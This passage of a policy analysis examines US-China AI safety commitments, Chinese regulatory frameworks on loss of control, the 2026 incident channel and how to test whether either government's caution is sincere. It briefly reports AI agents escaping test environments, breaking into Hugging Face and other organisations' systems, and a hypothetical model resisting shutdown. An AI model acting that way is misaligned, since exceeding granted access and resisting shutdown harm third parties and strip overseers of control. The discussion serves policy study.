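A side may not help itself by saying that it is afraid, because an unworried side has a reason to say the same. In the worked example, an unworried side gets 54 points if both race and 90 if it persuades a worried rival to hold back, so a convincing lie gains it 36. Two worried sides that come to trust each other each go from 30 to 70, a gain of 40. A worried side would therefore still come out ahead after a gesture that took away 38 points, but an unworried side would not, so the rival could believe the gesture. If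 a gesture takes the same number of points from both kinds of side, it has to take between 36 and 40, which is almost all that a worried side gains from trust.

Gestures are better if they hurt a side that plans to cheat more than an honest one. For example, any country that lets foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre gives up some secrecy. A country that intends to race also loses its chance of racing alone, because its rival will find out and race too.

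## Safety commitments and talks between the United States and China

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly agreed to let the other inspect its AI models or data centres. They had signed a declaration together, announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and said that people should stay in control of AI. Companies in both countries had made their own promises. Several of these steps followed warnings from AI researchers, but they were usually much weaker than the researchers wanted.

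### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first document on the dangers of advanced AI that both governments signed. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it at the British summit. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it, and that difficulty controlling them was part of the danger. They promised to study the risks together and to develop policies at home. The declaration set no limits on any model and gave nobody the job of checking whether countries kept their promises.

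Researchers probably helped to put catastrophic risk on the summit's agenda. Many had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI that May, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin held the first International Dialogue with Western scientists in the weeks before the summit. But China also had a diplomatic reason to attend, whether or not its scientists were worried, because it wanted a part in writing the rules. In October its foreign ministry had published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which, as MIRI notes, supported creating an international institution to govern AI within the United Nations framework.

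At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China, but two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each company promised to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a framework explaining how it would do this before the Paris summit of February 2025.

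Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments include a condition for stopping. For example, a company might set its limit at a model that can copy itself onto other computers without help. If tests show that a new model can do this, and no safeguard reliably prevents it, the company has promised not to develop the model further or release it. But the company chooses the limit, runs the tests and judges the safeguards itself, and no outside body can punish it for breaking the promise.

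The deadline for publishing safety frameworks was easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published theirs by about the time of the Paris summit. No leading Chinese company had done so by the end of 2025. That includes Zhipu, even though one of its founders, Tang Jie, signed the 2025 call for red lines. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a detailed framework with Concordia AI, but it is a state-backed institute and had not signed at Seoul.

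Signatures on summit statements are a poor guide to whether China or the United States is more worried about AGI. China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the ministers' statement there. Nine months later in Paris, China signed the final declaration and the United States refused. The Paris declaration was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, which a government can support without fearing AGI.

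### Promises by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed body. The signatories included DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which had signed at Seoul, so the document covers more of the important Chinese companies than the Seoul commitments do. The companies promised to set up teams to manage risk, test models by attacking them before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on the safety of advanced AI.

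Much of this resembles what Western companies had promised. The main omission is a point at which a company would stop. A signatory could test a model, find that it was good at helping people make weapons, record the result and release the model anyway without clearly violating its commitments.

The alliance consists largely of the companies it would have to check, so it is not an independent inspector. Officials could put pressure on a member that ignored the commitments, and Chinese companies have more reason to fear that than American companies have to fear embarrassment for breaking the Seoul commitments. But officials would have to care about the parts of the document that deal with catastrophe for them to apply pressure over those parts. The Asia Society found in 2026 that leading Chinese laboratories still treated safety mainly as satisfying regulators, so regulators' demands probably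 matter more than founders' beliefs.

### What Chinese regulators have written about loss of control

China's cyberspace regulator began to describe the risk of losing control of AI in September 2024, when it guided the publication of an AI Safety Governance Framework. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Self-copying and power seeking are two of the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing six months earlier. The drafters may have taken them from that meeting, which several government advisers attended, or from the same foreign literature the scientists had read.

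Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and went further, describing a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which the system gathers resources, replicates and seeks power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The framework also covers the risk of AI providing help with weapons of mass destruction.

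All of this is hard to dismiss as censorship by another name. But the framework is guidance, and a company can ignore it without breaking the law. It lists dangers for regulators and standards writers to consider, but doesn't specify what companies must do about them.

In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued more specific rules in the form of guidelines on AI agents. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, which could mean either an agent that deletes the wrong files or one that resists being switched off. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but AsiaOne reports that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies.

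Chinese regulators already make companies prove that a chatbot will avoid forbidden political topics before offering it to the public. They could also require tests of whether a model can aid cyberattacks, help make biological weapons or copy itself, since they have the staff and legal powers, and companies are used to obeying them. So far they have used these powers mainly to control content, either because they consider the other dangers less urgent or because they fear that strict tests would slow Chinese companies down.

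New legislation could change this. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into a broader AI law. China's 2025 emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, although such incidents could include a leak of personal data.

### What companies publish about dangerous models

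American companies publish much more than Chinese ones about what their models could do if misused or acting on their own. Chen gives two examples. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability under the company's framework. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

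DeepSeek, by contrast, documented no safety testing when it released the weights of its V3.2 model in 2025. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one contributor observes that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were also released in 2026, seemingly without close scrutiny, and that the government did not appear to check new models for cyber or biological abilities. A month after its release, Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. However, Chinese developers are in regular informal contact with regulators, so they may be testing more than they publish.

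The gap has legal as well as cultural causes. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures, and New York and the European Union have adopted similar requirements. China had no equivalent at the end of 2025.

A company can publish a lot about its models and still be reckless. OpenAI, for example, found out that Astra was dangerous by building it. But a rival government can only react to what it can see. American reports let Chinese officials judge how dangerous American models are, while people in Washington often have to wait until a Chinese model is released and test it themselves.

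Disclosing an accident can also give a rival country material for criticism. In July 2026, after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the website of the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published a commentary titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?). The commentary used OpenAI's own account to argue that America's market-led policy paid too little attention to safety (钟, 2026). A Chinese company considering whether to report an accident can expect similar criticism from American politicians, who would have less to quote if it reported nothing.

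### The talks of September 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, with no visible result. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit was clear, but neither side could inspect the other's command system to check compliance, and it did not restrict companies. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026, but according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), nobody signed anything.

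During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments went a little further. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements side by side. The two texts are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

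The two governments gave different accounts even of what to call AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term, CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports. The difference itself was unimportant, but it shows how easily one side can announce an agreement that the other describes as a courtesy.

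The channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and then broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might think the American government had attacked and prepare to retaliate. A call explaining that it was an accident, with technical details Chinese engineers could check against their own records, might stop them. Both governments can want such a channel even if one of them thinks talk of human extinction is nonsense.

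Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. A communication channel works only if each government trusts what the other tells it, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. Regular calls about small incidents would let each side learn how honest the other tends to be when little is at stake.

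Researchers may have affected the timing of the agreement. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days later, and the White House announced the channel on 25 September. But the two presidents had already discussed guardrails in May, and Trump was calling the danger a hoax less than two weeks before the agreement. Researchers' fears may have made the subject harder to leave off the agenda, but they had less effect on the content, since neither government agreed to slow anything down.

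On 29 September the White House also obtained a voluntary safety agreement, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, from American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). None of the companies named is Chinese. Three years after the Bletchley summit, each country was still obtaining commitments mainly from its own companies.

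### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned about an intelligence explosion. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) summarises the warning as saying that AI might then develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is somewhat looser than the English one, and some readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI improving itself.

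There is a good case for treating the article as a sign of policy. *Qiushi* exists to tell party officials how to think, and its editors are unlikely to have printed a warning about human survival without considering how officials would read it. The warning also fits earlier official statements. The regulator's framework had described a sudden leap in intelligence 14 months earlier, and in July Xi had called for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". On this view, the article stated more plainly a concern that officials already had.

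However, the article did not call for AI development to slow down, and some may read it as the journal's own view. Party journals also published opposing views within six months, so an article in one of them is not enough to make policy. In June, *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published Yang Jianlei's essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (杨, 2026), which treats AI as a tool for production with no consciousness or values of its own. The essay describes panic about machines replacing people as a fog that could lead to "strategic misjudgement", and urges China to seize its opportunity. An editor's note presents this essay and two others as different angles on the subject, for readers' reference.

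*Qiushi* has more authority than its sister journal, so the November article should count for more. It probably changes what officials can say. A ministry official who wants tests for loss of control can now cite the party's own journal, much as the founders of CnAISDA cited a party decision in 2024, though nobody is obliged to agree. The same warning in a Politburo statement would be stronger evidence of a change in policy, and a law or compulsory standard would be stronger still.

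Researchers' ideas had reached the party press by then. In January the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), in which Yi Zeng discusses superintelligence. The July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of escaping control completely, retells Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the planet into paper clips, and includes Yann LeCun's objections. It names no Chinese scientist, so in this case the attitudes of Western researchers are more visible than those of Yao or Zeng.

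Chinese companies had not changed their plans in response. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These are plans for what is called an "intelligence explosion" in English. If the government shares the journal's fear, it will eventually have to comment on these plans.

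### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told reporters the next day that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what the guardrails would be. China's short record of the meeting adds little. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain it. These positions are compatible if the guardrails apply only to specific dangers and involve only the two countries.

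The most definite claim came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

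The word "involved" could mean very little. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a machine-generated list is involved in each decision, even though he has only 36 seconds for each. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but it was clear what would violate it.

Researchers' influence is hard to see in this result. Most researchers who fear AGI worry about companies training stronger models or letting AI do the research. A rule about military decisions would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and would not affect Zhipu's plans. Soldiers and diplomats in both countries have wanted limits on military AI for years, for reasons that don't depend on superintelligence.

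### Is Chinese caution sincere?

Some people who follow these statements think the Chinese government is sincerely worried. MIRI's memo cites, among other evidence for this view, Xi's speech and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious but ignored threat. The regulator's framework and the agent guidelines are better evidence, because their main purpose is not to win foreign approval. China also has a practical reason to be afraid. In September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

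Others see a way to gain an advantage, since a country that is behind can ask for global rules knowing that they would hold the leader back more. In ChinaTalk's discussion, Jordan Schneider suspected that Xi's July speech was meant to manage foreigners. He compared it to Xi's 2017 speech at the World Economic Forum, where Xi presented himself as a defender of open trade before his government used economic pressure against South Korea, Japan and Australia.

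Beijing's response to Amodei's essay in September doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory that China is pretending to fear AI so that America will slow down. The foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes a government that issued warnings about AI while refusing to slow down. If Beijing were pretending, it could have welcomed the call for a slowdown, praised American scientists for their honesty and objected only to the limits on chips.

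China may talk about safety to look responsible beside Trump, to win influence over international rules and to attract other countries to Chinese models. None of these aims requires America to slow down, and they are harder to rule out than an attempt to make it do so. They would also explain why Chinese officials prefer general principles and UN bodies to limits on particular models.

Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, connects China's AI race to a third motive, the need to preserve the party's control. Threats to the political regime are among the six risks in Chen Yixin's essay. A party that has spent decades ensuring that no company, church or army can act independently of it has reason to fear a machine that could. This fear would be real, but it would lead to different policies from those Yao wants. The party might keep strong models from the public while building them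 for its own use.

These motives can coexist. A government can fear AI and also hope that its warnings will slow a rival, and different ministries can support the same sentence in a speech for different reasons.

### Chinese suspicion of American caution

Chinese analysts make almost the same accusation in reverse, as their replies to Amodei showed. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not become a way "to lock in existing technological advantages". The July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website ends by opposing any country that puts its own security above that of others.

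Chinese who suspect that American safety warnings are meant to slow China down have a better text to cite than Americans who suspect that China's warnings are meant to help it catch up. Amodei openly wants democracies to keep their lead, whereas no Chinese leader has said that catching up is the aim of China's warnings. But his frankness also suggests he is sincere, since someone trying to trick China into slowing down would have been wiser to leave out the demand for tighter chip controls. His essay reads more like the work of someone who is open about fearing both AI and the Chinese government.

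The accusation is weaker against Coxon, who gave up his job, and against the employees who told interviewers privately that they were afraid. It also doesn't fit the American government, which has mostly resisted calls to slow down. Chinese critics often treat American companies, researchers and officials as a single actor with one plan, just as Americans treat a speech by Xi as evidence of what DeepSeek's engineers think.

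In an assurance game, suspicion of this kind can keep a race going even if both governments are afraid.

### Conduct that would tell the readings apart

Speeches cannot settle whether China's caution about AI is sincere or strategic, because the government would say nearly the same things in either case. Suppose an American official considers the two equally likely. He thinks there is a 90% chance that a sincere government would call for human control of AI, and an 80% chance that a strategic one would. When Xi Jinping makes that call, the official should raise his estimate of sincerity only from 50% to 53%.

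Suppose that Chinese regulators block all release of a profitable Chinese model because it resisted being shut down in a test. The official thinks there is a 30% chance that a sincere government would do this within a year, and a 5% chance that a strategic one would. If it happens, his estimate that the government is sincere should rise from 50% to 86%. If it doesn't, the estimate should fall only to 42%, because a sincere government might not have met such a model yet. The numbers are invented, but they show why one costly act can be stronger evidence of sincerity than years of statements, and why the absence of such an act is only weak evidence of insincerity.

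The same tests apply to both countries:

| Conduct | Why it would be informative | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a leading domestic model because it might escape control | It costs the country's own companies money and prestige | No known Chinese case; the White House intervened over American models, but because of cyberattacks |
| Limiting how far companies automate AI research | It gives up speed where the race is fastest | No binding limit in either country |
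| Reporting its own accidents through the incident channel | It gives a rival embarrassing information | No known use |
| Accepting the inspections it asks of others | It makes cheating harder | No agreement |
| Backing a slowdown that leaves its relative position no better | It removes the main selfish motive | Neither government has done so |

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering restrictions on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A ban on exports alone would be weak evidence that the government fears the models, because a government that valued a model as a weapon would also keep it from foreigners. Restrictions that also applied inside China would be stronger evidence, and the strongest would be restrictions that applied to the security services.

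ChinaTalk's contributors predicted what Beijing would do when a Chinese company built a model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos. Schneider gave a 65% chance to a staged release, in which ministries and trusted companies would get the model first. Irene Zhang thought it more likely that the state would keep the model secret, giving that a 45% chance. In both scenarios the state also uses the model against other countries' systems, although either outcome would look like caution to Washington. The staged release differs in giving ministries and state companies time to fix their own weaknesses before the public gets a version of the model.

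The most useful evidence of American motives would be a safety proposal that was separate from the chip controls. The United States could offer to share its methods for detecting models that deceive their testers, or agree to limits on automated research that applied equally to both countries, without asking China to accept a permanent disadvantage in chips. A refusal would lend some support to the suspicion that China's caution is strategic. Without such an offer, Chinese analysts will go on assuming that American fears about AI are really about China.

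The incident channel offers the easiest test of whether either government is sincere about safety. Accidents with AI agents were frequent enough in 2026 that both countries will probably soon have something to report. If a government reports that a model from one of its own companies has escaped, before anyone abroad has noticed, it reveals something that a merely strategic government would prefer to keep secret. A government that calls only to complain about the other's accidents is using the channel for political advantage.
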